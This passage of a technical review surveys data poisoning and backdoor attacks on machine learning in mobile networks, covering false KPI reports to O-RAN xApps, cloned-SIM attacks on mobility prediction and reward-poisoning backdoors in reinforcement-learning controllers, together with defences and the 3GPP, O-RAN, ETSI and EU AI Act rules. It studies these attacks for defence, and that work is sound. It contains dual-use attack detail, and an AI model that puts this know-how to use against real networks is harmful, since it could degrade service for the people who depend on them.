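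Ma and colleagues' own defence screens clients in two stages. Each client first computes a few statistics about its update, such as the update's size relative to the global model and how much of the change is concentrated in 1% of the parameters. The server combines these into a trust score and excludes the bottom 20% of clients. The top half transmit their updates together over the air. The remaining 30% send theirs separately, and the server inspects them one network layer at a time, because a backdoor that hardly shows in the whole model may stand out in a single layer. The server later uses a reputation score to remove clients that fail repeatedly.

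They tested the defence on RML2016.10a, the dataset behind most of the modulation experiments, as well as on news text and images. In the radio test, the strongest backdoor worked on 99.97% of triggered signals without the defence and on 12.65% with it. Guessing among the 11 modulations would give about 9%. Accuracy on clean signals was 78%, compared with 80% without an attack. Both stages contributed. When the first stage used only the size of the update, one attack on the image classifier still succeeded 90% of the time. When the second stage used whole models instead of layers, another succeeded 62% of the time. A round took 20.9 seconds, compared with 17.1 for FedSAC.

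These results depend on clients reporting their statistics truthfully. Ma and colleagues assume a trusted interface that computes the statistics from the update the client actually sends, and they describe the first stage as a coarse screen, not a guarantee. Without this interface, a hostile client could report the statistics of an honest update, enter the trusted half and then transmit a different update over the air. The server would see only the sum, so it could not tell which client had lied. Secure hardware in each device might provide the interface, but an attacker who controls the radio could still change the signal after the hardware measures the update.

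## Corrupted measurements in network control software

A hostile client in federated learning has to corrupt the model. In an Open RAN network, an attacker may be able to change the network's behaviour with false measurements alone, because control software acts on reported measurements within a second. Researchers often call these false live inputs poisoning too, so for each experiment it matters what the attacker changed.

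### How a measurement becomes a command

O-RAN's control software runs on the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which comes in two versions. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which make decisions in 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's management system and runs rApps, which take longer than a second and can send policies to the near-real-time RIC. Mayhoub and colleagues also describe dApps, a research proposal for programs that would run inside the base station and react in under 10 milliseconds.

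The near-real-time loop starts when the base station's distributed and central units send KPIs to the RIC over the E2 interface. The RIC stores them in a database called the shared data layer, which several xApps can use. An xApp reads the KPIs and chooses an action, such as moving a phone to another cell. The RIC sends the command back over E2, the base station carries it out, and the next KPIs reflect the result.

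*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis et al., 2025) describes a simple xApp that assigns resource blocks, the units of frequency and time that a base station shares out among phones. Suppose it allots one block for every 2 Mbps, and a phone is getting the 20 Mbps it should, but its KPI shows 14. The xApp gives the phone three more blocks, which it doesn't need, and in a busy cell other phones go without them.

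### Where false measurements can enter

The weakest attacker controls only a phone. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phone that reports low throughput while receiving data quickly. A phone can falsify only the values that the network takes from it, so misleading a whole cell would require many phones.

Whoever runs a cell can falsify everything it reports. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a cell sent falsified live KPIs to the traffic-steering xApp, which decides which cell should serve each phone. This raised the cell's average load from its normal 4.27 phones to 10.61. An operator that earns money from the traffic it carries would have a motive to do this. A detector recognised the false reports with 99.2% accuracy.

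An attacker can also intercept traffic on the E2 interface and change the KPIs before they reach the RIC. Encryption with authentication prevents this and adds little overhead. When Groen and colleagues added it to E2, each packet took less than 50 microseconds longer to process. The main overhead was processor time, but the fastest encryption method could handle 1,370 Mbps, while E2 traffic for ten phones averaged only 3.5 Mbps. Encryption does not protect against a compromised base station, which sends its false reports over a properly encrypted link.

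Encryption doesn't stop a hostile xApp, because the RIC has already decrypted the data by the time xApps use it. An xApp with write access to the shared data layer can change the KPIs that another vendor's xApp is about to read. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious xApp used this method to change the live inputs to a program that classifies interference. An operator could prevent such attacks by letting each xApp write only its own results.

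To poison training data, an attacker has to get false records into the history that the operator trains on, which is usually stored in the management system. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) linked the threats listed in O-RAN specifications to published experiments. It found dozens of listed threats but little or no experimental work for the management system, the distributed unit and the cloud platform.

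### False reports to a running controller

Alimohammadi and colleagues studied live inputs. They ran a commercial O-RAN emulator for three hours with 50 devices and three base stations, and recorded six KPIs for each device every second: throughput, resource blocks used and packets sent, each for uplink and downlink. They then replaced the true KPIs with false ones for randomly chosen devices and time periods. To generate the false values, they fitted a normal distribution to each device's KPIs, multiplied its mean and covariance by 1.2 to 1.5, and sampled from the scaled distribution.

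A neural network that processes sequences of reports detected between 62% and 99% of the false data. It did best with long sequences and large changes. An attacker who exaggerates only slightly is harder to catch but probably does less harm.

The detector needed 40 to 50 milliseconds for each check. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider this fast enough for a loop that allows 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, but it's too slow for the fastest xApps. Long sequences add further delay because each record covered one second. A detector that reads ten records may have to wait ten seconds after an attack begins before all ten are false.

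The same method produced the false values in both the training and test data, so the results do not show how the detector would handle a different kind of falsification. The experiment also did not measure harm to the network. Alimohammadi and colleagues instead reasoned through six uses of KPIs and rated the danger as high for two of them, traffic steering and energy saving. False KPIs could cause many bad handovers during traffic steering, and could lead the controller to switch off cells that people are using when it tries to save energy.

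Groen and colleagues measured how false KPIs change a controller's decisions. Their controller, an xApp, divided 50 resource blocks among three network slices and chose a scheduling policy for each slice. They call the experiment data poisoning, but they added random noise to the KPIs of an already trained controller, so this too was an attack on live inputs. Over 200 runs, more than 95% of the controller's actions differed from those it took with the true KPIs.

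That figure overstates the damage because it counts shifting a single resource block from one slice to another as a different action, so the size of the changes is more informative. Groen and colleagues put an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the KPIs into a few numbers and so discards some of the noise, in front of the controller. With it, slicing decisions stayed more than 13 times closer to the originals, and scheduling decisions about twice as close.

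### Phones that seem to jump between cells

False data can also come from phones that report their signal accurately. The core network's analytics function, NWDAF, can predict where a phone will go next so that the network can prepare resources there. It learns to do this from records of which base stations each phone has connected to.

Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, simulated 10,000 commuters on the real layout of a mobile network in India. They trained a predictor on four days of movements and tested it on the fifth. A prediction counted as correct only if both the base station and the length of stay were right. Accuracy was 75% for commuters. In separate simulations, it was 45% for people who moved like taxi drivers and 38% for those who moved like street vendors.

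In the most effective attack, the attacker clones a phone's subscriber identity and leaves two devices with that identity near different base stations. The devices take turns connecting, so the network records one phone moving back and forth even though neither device moves. Pairs work better than larger groups because fewer devices sit idle. Over ten time steps, ten devices produce 50 false movements in pairs but only 10 as a single group. With 100 hostile devices, the predictor's accuracy for the commuter network fell from 75% to 40%.

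This drop is a poor measure of service to real customers, because accuracy for legitimate phones did not fall. The attack altered live inputs and left the trained model unchanged. The average fell because it included the jumping phones, whose movements the model could not predict. These phones were about 1% of the devices but produced a very large number of records. In the data used to test a defence, 200 hostile devices working in pairs produced 142,560 movements, while all 10,000 commuters produced 110,811.

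The greater danger is that an operator who sees accuracy fall may conclude that customers' habits have changed and retrain the model on recent data. The false movements would then become training data, which is data poisoning in the strict sense. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn of this but did not test a retrained model.

The defence sorts the records into two clusters before any retraining. It separated the jumping phones from real ones because the jumping phones stayed at each base station for the same length of time. An attacker could vary the timing, though longer stays would produce fewer false records. The operator could also reject journeys too fast for any vehicle, which would force the attacker to use base stations close together.

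The attack depends on cloning SIM cards, and Al Atiiq and colleagues cite work that extracted the secret key from 4G SIMs. A network that makes cloning difficult would largely prevent the attack. In another version that needs no clones, the attacker carries many ordinary phones along the same route. This version had little effect, and for the taxi-like movements it slightly raised average accuracy because the carried phones were easier to predict than legitimate users' phones.

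### Poisoned training data on a private 5G network

Factories and other industrial sites can run their own 5G networks. In *Exploring Multiclass Data Poisoning within an Industrial 5G Private Network*, Paracha, Baiyekusi and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned training data for such a network. They tested four kinds of model at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%: a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests; a random forest, which combines many such trees; a support vector machine; and a neural network.

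At 20% poisoning, performance fell by about 6–7% for the support vector machine, the random forest and the decision tree, and by 2% for the neural network. Paracha and colleagues conclude that all the poisoned models made the network unstable instead of improving it. A controller can turn a few wrong predictions into a run of bad commands, so the network can become unstable even when the loss in performance would usually seem minor. The neural network lost less performance overall, but this is not evidence that it resists backdoors.

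### How a controller learns a backdoor

Many experimental xApps use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. At each step $t$ it observes the KPIs $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that says how well the network then performed. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the largest expected total

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

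where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. These controllers have no labels for an attacker to flip, but changing the reward has a similar effect.

Suppose a controller can give a network slice either 30 resource blocks, for a reward of 0.8, or 3 blocks, for a reward of 0.1. It normally learns to give 30. An attacker puts a trigger, such as an unusual combination of KPI values, into some of the training observations. Whenever the trigger is present, the attacker adds 1 to the reward for giving 3 blocks and subtracts 1 from the reward for giving 30. The rewards are then 1.1 and −0.2, so the controller learns to give the slice only 3 blocks when the trigger is present and still gives it 30 at other times.

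Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, compare four ways of planting such a backdoor:

- TrojDRL changes observations and rewards while the controller is collecting experience.
- BadRL does the same, but only at the steps where the choice of action matters most.
- SleeperNets waits until a training episode has finished and then rewrites its rewards, using what happened later in the episode.
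- Q-Incept adds invented steps to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which some controllers learn.

All four alter training data, and all four need the attacker to send the trigger as a live input later.

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) tested TrojDRL and SleeperNets on a slicing controller. They trained the controller on 73 hours of KPIs from Colosseum, a large radio network emulator, where seven base stations served 42 phones. The controller could choose among 21 ways to divide 50 resource blocks. The attacker wanted it to give only 3 blocks to the slice that carries ordinary mobile broadband.

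They tried two triggers. One used values within the normal range: 19 connected phones and a power reading of 15. The other used impossible values, such as a download buffer holding −1 bytes. SleeperNets had these success rates:

| Observations poisoned | Trigger within the normal range | Impossible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% |
| 25% | 1% | 2% |

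TrojDRL succeeded less than 1% of the time at every poisoning rate. Lacava and colleagues attribute this to its fixed changes to the reward, which cannot adapt to different network conditions.

The failure of SleeperNets at 25% is harder to explain. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the controller may have learned to ignore KPIs that no longer matched the rewards. They also suggest that it may have started always choosing the attacker's action, which would have made the attack stop. But a controller that always chose that action would also choose it when triggered, so the success rate should have been high. The failure offers no protection, since an attacker could poison 1% instead.

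Checking inputs would have stopped both triggers. A simple range check rejects a negative buffer value. A comparison with the dataset would have exposed the other trigger, because the dataset had no case with 19 phones and its power reading was always either 0 or 31. To pass such checks, an attacker would need a trigger made of values that occur in practice, but normal measurements might then set off the backdoor by accident.

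Lacava and colleagues then ran a poisoned xApp on a live emulated network with one phone. After they sent the trigger, the phone's slice went from about 30 resource blocks to 3, and its download speed fell by 87% on average, about what one would expect from losing 90% of the blocks. About one trigger in ten failed, so the controller sometimes briefly gave the slice more blocks.

The attacker in these tests is a vendor who trains the xApp and sells it to the operator. Lacava and colleagues think an attacker who can change only the data is much less likely in O-RAN, because controllers have to complete their main training offline. The tests are therefore better evidence of the danger of buying a controller, which is similar to that of downloading an encoder, than of the danger of collecting KPIs from phones that send false reports. Lacava and colleagues also left out the autoencoder that had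 helped in Groen and colleagues' test, so that they could see how each poisoned KPI affected the controller's decisions.

### Removing the trigger from the measurements

An operator who buys a finished xApp may be unable to inspect or retrain it. ORAN-DEFEND instead cleans the KPIs before the xApp receives them. It relies on the tendency of KPIs to move together. For example, when the signal gets worse, the bit rate falls and errors rise.

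A simple example has only two KPIs, bit rate and signal quality, each scaled to average 0. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, all normal readings lie on a straight line. A trigger that adds 1 to the bit rate and subtracts 1 from the signal quality moves a reading off the line, and replacing that reading with the nearest point on the line removes the trigger completely. But a trigger that subtracts 1 from both moves the reading along the line. The result looks like a reading from an ordinary bad connection, and the repair doesn't change it.

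The real system uses eight KPIs over 20 time steps, which makes 160 numbers. From clean recordings, Uddin and colleagues find the 20 directions in which these numbers vary most. They replace each new set of readings $s$ with

$$\hat{s} = \mu + U U^{\top} (s - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average clean reading and the columns of $U$ are the 20 directions. The distance between $s$ and $\hat{s}$ also serves as an alarm. The system raises it when the distance is greater than for 99% of the clean readings.

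Uddin and colleagues tested this on Colosseum data with all four attacks. When they restricted the trigger to changes outside the normal directions, the repair restored 100% of the lost reward. The alarm scored between 0.98 and 1, where 1 means it separates clean and triggered readings perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A real attacker would not accept that restriction. In a second test, the trigger simply made the connection look bad, with lower bit rates and more errors. The table shows how much of the trigger lay outside the normal directions, and how much of the lost reward two kinds of repair restored:

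| Attack | Trigger outside normal variation | Restored by ORAN-DEFEND's linear repair | Restored by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

For the last three attacks, the alarm scored only 0.52 to 0.62, and some triggered readings looked more normal than clean ones. A small neural network that used ratios and other combinations of KPIs separated triggered from clean readings perfectly, but it was trained on examples of both, and an operator would not normally have examples of an unknown trigger. The autoencoder is more useful because it was trained only on clean readings.

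Even the autoencoder's results may be too optimistic. The controller in this experiment had only two actions, one that maintained service and one that harmed it, so the right choice was always the same. Replacing every reading with the average would probably also have restored the reward, although it would have discarded all the information a real controller needs. The test shows that these repairs can remove a trigger, but not that a controller with many useful options would still make good decisions afterwards. Having only two actions may also help explain why TrojDRL worked here after failing against Lacava and colleagues' controller, which had 21. TrojDRL also placed the trigger in about half of the training episodes in this experiment.

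The defence itself can be poisoned. The linear repair against BadRL had restored almost everything, but it restored nothing when 10% of the recordings used to find the normal directions contained the second test's trigger. An operator would have to make these recordings in a controlled test cell rather than take them from the live network.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep Partition Aggregation protects a model during training instead. The developer splits the training data into several parts, using a hash of each example to decide which part it goes into. The developer then trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every answer. Each example the attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

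Suppose 15 models vote 11 to 4 for an answer. Each corrupted vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Three corrupted votes would leave the answer ahead 8 to 7, but a fourth would make it lose 7 to 8. In general, the answer is safe against $c$ corrupted votes as long as the lead is greater than $2c$. Altering an existing training example can affect two models, because the new hash may move the example from one part of the training data to another.

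This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, but only if there are few of them. With 15 models, even a unanimous answer is safe against only seven corrupted votes, and eight well-placed examples might be enough to corrupt eight models. Using more models would raise that limit, but each would have less training data.

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. Their paper is about O-RAN, but the training data they altered were CIFAR-10 photographs, not network measurements. With 15 models, accuracy stayed at around 80% as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 40%. The poison caused the system to misclassify less than 1% of targeted images at poisoning rates up to 15%, but 28% at a rate of 40%.

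The guarantee can't explain these results. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten categories. Even if the lowest poisoning rate, 5%, referred to a single category, 250 images would be poisoned, or about 17 for each model. Every model would have trained on some poisoned images, leaving no clean models to vote. The protection at these rates was observed in experiments with one attack, and another attack might do better.

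With 500 models, each had only 100 images to learn from, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Training them used over 200 watt-hours more than training 15, an increase of just over 10%. The amount of poisoning did not clearly affect energy use. Losada and colleagues did not measure the energy used by one undefended model, so the extra energy needed for the 15-model defence is unknown. They also point out that running many models takes time, which matters for an xApp that must respond within milliseconds.

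Network data would need a different way of dividing the examples. One hostile phone can send thousands of reports, and hashing each report separately would spread them across all 15 models. An operator could instead hash the identity of the phone or cell, so that all reports from one source go to the same model. Three hostile cells could then corrupt at most three votes, however many reports they sent. However, the models might disagree more often because each would learn from different places. Closer votes are easier to overturn.

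## What telecom standards and law require

An operator can group training data by source phone or cell only if the network records where the data came from. Standards could require these records and other protections against poisoning. So far, the mobile standards bodies have focused on who may send data or models and how they are transmitted, and have left protection against poisoning to the companies that build the models.

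### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

3GPP divides its work among specialised groups. SA1 defines the services the system should provide, SA2 designs the architecture, and SA3 handles security and privacy (Jain, 2024). RAN3 specifies how base stations exchange the data that learned models need. The O-RAN Alliance writes the specifications for the RIC and its open interfaces, and its Work Group 11 handles security. ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, is one of the seven organisations behind 3GPP and has a separate committee on the security of AI in general.

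3GPP usually begins with a study, which it publishes as a Technical Report. The study describes problems, called key issues, and compares possible solutions. If the members agree on a solution, they write it into a Technical Specification, such as TS 33.501, which defines 5G security. Only the specification is binding. It is not law, but a vendor has to follow it to claim that its equipment conforms, and an operator can demand conformity in a purchase contract.

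3GPP's drafting rules reserve the word "shall" for mandatory requirements and bar it from Technical Reports. SA3's studies still use it under the heading "Potential security requirements", where "the 5G system shall" introduces a proposed requirement.

### The 2022 draft on data poisoning

3GPP's SA3 group addressed data poisoning in TR 33.877, *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022). The study covered three uses of AI in the radio access network that the radio groups had chosen: saving energy, balancing load and managing handovers. Its November 2022 draft listed robustness against data poisoning as one of two key issues.

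The draft explains that phones and base stations supply the data that trains the models, which then influence the network, so an attacker who controls some of these devices could use that data to affect the network. The three uses give the attacker "a potential control knob" over energy consumption, load and mobility. Possible results include outages and poor service. However, the "Potential security requirements" section contains only "N/A" and a note that leaves countermeasures "to the implementation", meaning to each vendor.

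The text came from a proposal Ericsson had submitted a month earlier, *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022). Ericsson gave two reasons for setting no requirement. The first was that the effect of poisoning depends on the model, and vendors may use different models for the same task. 3GPP standardises a model's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself.

The second reason was that an attacker would not know which of the three uses a network had switched on or which algorithm it ran, and might have no way to tell whether an attack was working. Ericsson called this a black-box attack and left its impact for further study.

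By November, SA3 had changed "black box" to "grey box" and accepted that an attacker may know something about the uses a network supports. However, the next sentence of its text still described an attacker without that knowledge. SA3 kept its conclusion even though the change weakened one of the two reasons for it.

### How well the reasoning holds

Attackers often need less knowledge than Ericsson assumed. The attacker in Luo and colleagues' study succeeded without knowing the fusion rule or the defences, and the attack on mobility prediction needed no knowledge of the predictor's design.

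An attacker can also get feedback from the network's behaviour. According to the draft, an energy-saving system may switch a cell off when expected traffic falls below a fixed threshold, and anyone with a phone nearby can check whether the cell is still transmitting. Suppose an attacker creates false load on ten nights and finds the cell off on three of them, then does nothing on ten other nights and finds it off on nine. If the false load had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur only about 1% of the time, so twenty nights are enough to show that the attack probably works.

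This example concerns false live inputs. An attacker who poisons training data gets feedback more slowly, because they have to wait until the operator retrains the model and may not know when that happens. Ericsson's point is therefore stronger for training-data poisoning, but slow feedback would not deter someone who only wants to cause general damage.

The argument about different models is better. The median, for instance, protects some systems but not others, and it can lower accuracy even without an attack. If 3GPP had required every vendor to use it, some systems would have become worse.

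3GPP could still set requirements that work with any model, without naming an algorithm. It could require a network to record the source of each training example, to let the operator remove one source's data and retrain, and to keep an earlier version of the model in case the new one fails. All three concern data handling and interfaces, which 3GPP already standardises.

SA3 took this approach to a related problem at about the same time. One key issue in 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023) concerns core-network functions that misbehave because of wrong settings or corrupted data. SA3 proposed that the network should be able to detect such functions from data it collects about them, with a note leaving the detection method, such as a learned model, to the vendor. SA3 could have written the same kind of requirement for poisoning.

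### How the poisoning study ended

SA3 returned to the subject in Berlin in May 2023. Nokia submitted a discussion paper on the effects of black-box poisoning, an update to the key issue and a solution, and Ericsson proposed a conclusion. The list of decisions published by 3GPP (2023) marks all four documents as "noted", which means that the group did not approve them. It did approve Ericsson's conclusion on a third key issue, added to the study since the November draft.

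The paperwork that followed does not record the disagreement. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), a draft cover sheet introducing the study to the plenary, listed no outstanding or contentious issues. The plenary, the higher body that approves SA3's reports, met in Taipei in mid-June. According to 3GPP's version history, the report came under change control, the status of an approved document, on 20 June, and version 18.0.0 followed two days later.

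### Later studies of models and training data

TR 33.738 deals with the core network's analytics function, the NWDAF. Several NWDAFs can train a model together by federated learning, and SA3 recognised that an unauthorised participant could harm the result. It proposed requiring authorisation both for the server to include a client and for the client to join.

The same study covers the storage and sharing of trained models. A network can keep them in a repository called the ADRF, where other network functions can fetch them. SA3 worried mainly about theft, since models are usually a vendor's property. Under the existing rules, the network could check whether a function was allowed to use the repository, but not whether the model's owner had allowed it to fetch that particular model. SA3 also warned that the repository might be compromised.

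Of the 20 solutions in the report, nine have titles about authorising or securing the transfer of models, and four about admission to federated learning. None of the titles mentions poisoned data. This work led to binding rules on storing and sharing models, which are now in an annex section of TS 33.501.

An April 2024 draft of TR 33.784, 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML*, extends the approach to vertical federated learning. Participants in this kind of learning hold different data about the same users, whereas those in ordinary, horizontal federated learning hold the same sort of data about different users. For example, an operator might know where a group of phones has been, while a video company knows what their owners watched. The draft again warns that an unauthorised participant could damage the model, and again proposes authorisation. But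 the video company would be authorised, and the operator could not inspect the viewing records behind its contribution.

The study closest to crowd-sourced data is TR 33.785, which SA3 prepared for approval in February 2026. It concerns models that run on phones and are trained on measurements the network collects from many phones. The network can pass these measurements to an outside server, such as a phone maker's. False measurements from some phones could affect a model that many others use. The cover sheet, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026), lists checking users' consent, authenticating and authorising the connections, and protecting the data on its way to the collecting function and the outside server, but does not mention whether the measurements are true.

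SA3 has not yet decided whether AI will be a separate area in its main 6G security study, TR 33.801-01. The February 2026 version of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) has seven security areas, none of them on AI. That month, eleven organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE, proposed adding one in 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). Their text contains an introduction and empty headings for the key issues, so it would not have committed the group to work on poisoning. Another version added China Mobile, China Unicom and Vivo as supporters.

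Support from so many competitors makes an AI area likely at some point, and Ericsson included AI security in an April 2026 article on SA3's main 6G topics. But the group would have to divide its time between AI and other topics, and Nokia puts protection against future quantum computers first on its list of 6G security studies. The AI area's scope could also be narrow. In 2025, an earlier proposal to 3GPP placed the design and security of AI algorithms outside the organisation's remit, as Ericsson had in 2022.

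### What authentication can establish

Most of these studies rely on authentication, authorisation and encryption. Suppose a phone measures a signal strength $x$ and sends the network a report $m$. It attaches a short code, computed from the report and a secret key $k$ that only the phone and the network hold:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$$

The network recomputes the code from the report it receives and accepts the report if the two codes match. A match shows that somebody with the key sent $m$ and that nobody changed it on the way. The check does not use the true measurement $x$, so if the phone measured −80 dBm and reports −118 dBm, the code for −118 is still valid.

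These protections still stop some of the attacks in the experiments:

| Attack | Do authentication, authorisation and encryption stop it? |
|---|---|
| Fake base stations join federated training | Yes, if the server admits only the operator's own stations |
| Someone changes KPIs on their way to the RIC | Yes, if the link checks that data arrives unchanged |
| An xApp overwrites the KPIs that another xApp reads | Yes, if each xApp may write only its own results |
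| Cloned SIMs make one phone seem to jump between cells | No, because the clone holds a genuine key |
| A genuine cell exaggerates its own figures | No |
| A vendor sells an xApp with a backdoor | No, because the vendor is an authorised supplier |

The attackers in the first three rows lack permission, while those in the last two are legitimate members of the system. The cloned SIM falls in between, since the attacker is an outsider using a legitimate member's key. 3GPP's SA3 group acknowledged the general problem in TR 33.738, writing that if a core-network function (NF) is misconfigured or corrupted, "the assumption of trust on that NF becomes invalid", even if the network has authenticated it.

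Authorisation matters most when the group is open to many strangers. In a small group of known members, each one has a lot of influence. If an operator trains a model across five NWDAFs, an attacker who takes over one controls 20% of the participants, the same share as the fake base stations that defeated every standard aggregation rule in the Milan traffic experiment.

Authentication also makes other defences possible, such as limiting each subscriber's measurements and removing a hostile phone's data before retraining. 3GPP has therefore supplied a necessary part of a defence, but an operator that adds no other defences will train on whatever its authenticated devices report.

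### The O-RAN Alliance and ETSI

The O-RAN Alliance goes further than 3GPP in naming the threat. *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, from the alliance's Work Group 11, lists training data poisoning among the threats to machine learning. Vendors and operators can use a threat model to decide what to defend, but it does not require them to build a particular defence.

The Alliance sets its binding rules in a separate security requirements specification. The E2 link to the RIC must support encryption, proof of the sender's identity and protection against changes, and suppliers must sign their application packages. The backdoored slicing controller that Lacava and colleagues tested would pass a signature check if its vendor had trained and signed it.

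In a report on data privacy, the O-RAN Alliance's research group calls the trustworthiness of training data and models a critical security consideration (O-RAN Alliance, 2025). The report is a research contribution, so vendors do not have to follow it.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) covers defences in more detail. It treats poisoning and backdoors separately and sorts the defences against each into two kinds. Model-enhancement measures change the model or its training. Training a semantic receiver with random waveforms and correct labels would be an example. Model-agnostic measures leave the model unchanged and operate outside it. Cleaning KPIs before a purchased xApp reads them would be an example. The distinction matters to operators because they often cannot retrain the models they buy and so have to rely on model-agnostic measures.

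The report covers all kinds of AI. ETSI followed it with *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), which focuses on the telecom industry. Both are Technical Reports, so they inform vendors without binding them.

ETSI has also published a standard, EN 304 223, that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general. It requires developers who train on public data to document where they got it and how they used it, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They also have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A developer who used RadioML could meet the first requirement by naming DeepSig's website, but would have no published hash to show that the download was genuine. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory.

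### Advice from equipment makers

In a white paper on securing machine learning in telecom products, the vendor Ericsson lists data poisoning and weaknesses in open-source software among the problems that can arise while developers build and run models. It recommends adding automated security controls to the development process from an early stage.

This advice is consistent with Ericsson's position in 3GPP, where it wanted vendors to choose the countermeasures. Ericsson has a commercial interest in this, because a detailed standard would restrict its designs and might force it to reveal how its models work. The technical argument against a single compulsory defence is still sound. But if each vendor chooses its own defences, an operator cannot easily compare them, and can learn little about how well a model resists poisoning from its conformity with 3GPP's specifications.

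An operator can fill part of this gap through its purchase contracts. It could ask a vendor to disclose where the training data came from, show how the model performs when a stated share of that data is false, and provide a way to revert to an earlier version. It could also ask for the certificate suggested in the joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and other agencies. A large operator has the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but the owner of a factory with a small private 5G network probably does not.

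### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The article also covers inputs designed to make a model fail and the poisoning of pre-trained components, which would include a tampered encoder.

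A further provision requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. A fusion centre that retrained on its own past decisions would create such a loop.

The article does not set a poisoning rate that a system must withstand or prescribe a test. Its duties also apply only to high-risk systems, and most of the network models that researchers have attacked probably do not qualify.

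The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Public mobile networks count as such infrastructure because the Act's introductory text refers to a list in another EU law that includes their operators. It is harder to determine which systems are safety components. The introductory text describes them as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

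A traffic forecaster, a beam predictor or a modulation classifier does not fit that description, but a model that controls the fire alarm in a building housing core-network computers might. The introductory text also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which would leave out a detector meant only to find poisoned reports.

It is less clear whether the Act treats controllers that can cut off service as safety components. If poisoning led an energy-saving model to switch off the only cell in a valley, people there might be unable to call an ambulance. The Act's formal definition includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, which could cover this model. But the model's purpose is to save power, and the Act's introductory text suggests that safety components are systems meant to protect. The narrower reading, which would exclude the model, seems more likely,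 but an operator could not rely on it with confidence.

The Act also treats some AI safety components of regulated products, including radio equipment, as high-risk if an outside body must assess the product. This rule could apply to a particular device, but it does not make every model in a base station high-risk.

Even systems that qualify as high-risk have more time to comply. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

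In the meantime, another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires providers of public networks to manage security risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, whether or not the systems use AI. It has no specific rule on poisoned training data, so national regulators have to judge whether an operator's precautions are adequate.

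## How realistic the experiments are

Many defences against poisoning lower accuracy even when nobody attacks, so whether one is worth using depends on how likely an attack is. In the image tests of federated learning, plain averaging was 82% accurate without an attack and 37% accurate under the attack called Little Is Enough, while Krum was 73% accurate in both cases. If an attack has probability $p$, plain averaging has an expected accuracy of $(82 - 45p)\%$, which is higher than Krum's when $p$ is less than 0.2. Plain averaging is therefore the better choice for an operator who thinks an attack is less likely than that, if all errors are equally harmful.

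*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025) cites a similar calculation for evasion. If a model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of its inputs, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate (0.95 × 0.99) to be worth using. Most poisoning experiments do not help estimate $p$, because they begin with the attacker already in place.

### How much training data outsiders can reach

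The best evidence on outsiders' access to training data comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in companies across many industries. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6% said the data was not accessible.

Data that outsiders cannot access may still have come from a public source. The table compares the share of training data that attackers altered in published papers with the share that the practitioners took from public sources. Most of the papers are about images. About a fifth of the practitioners did not answer, and the figures marked "under" are upper estimates.

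| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Practitioners who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

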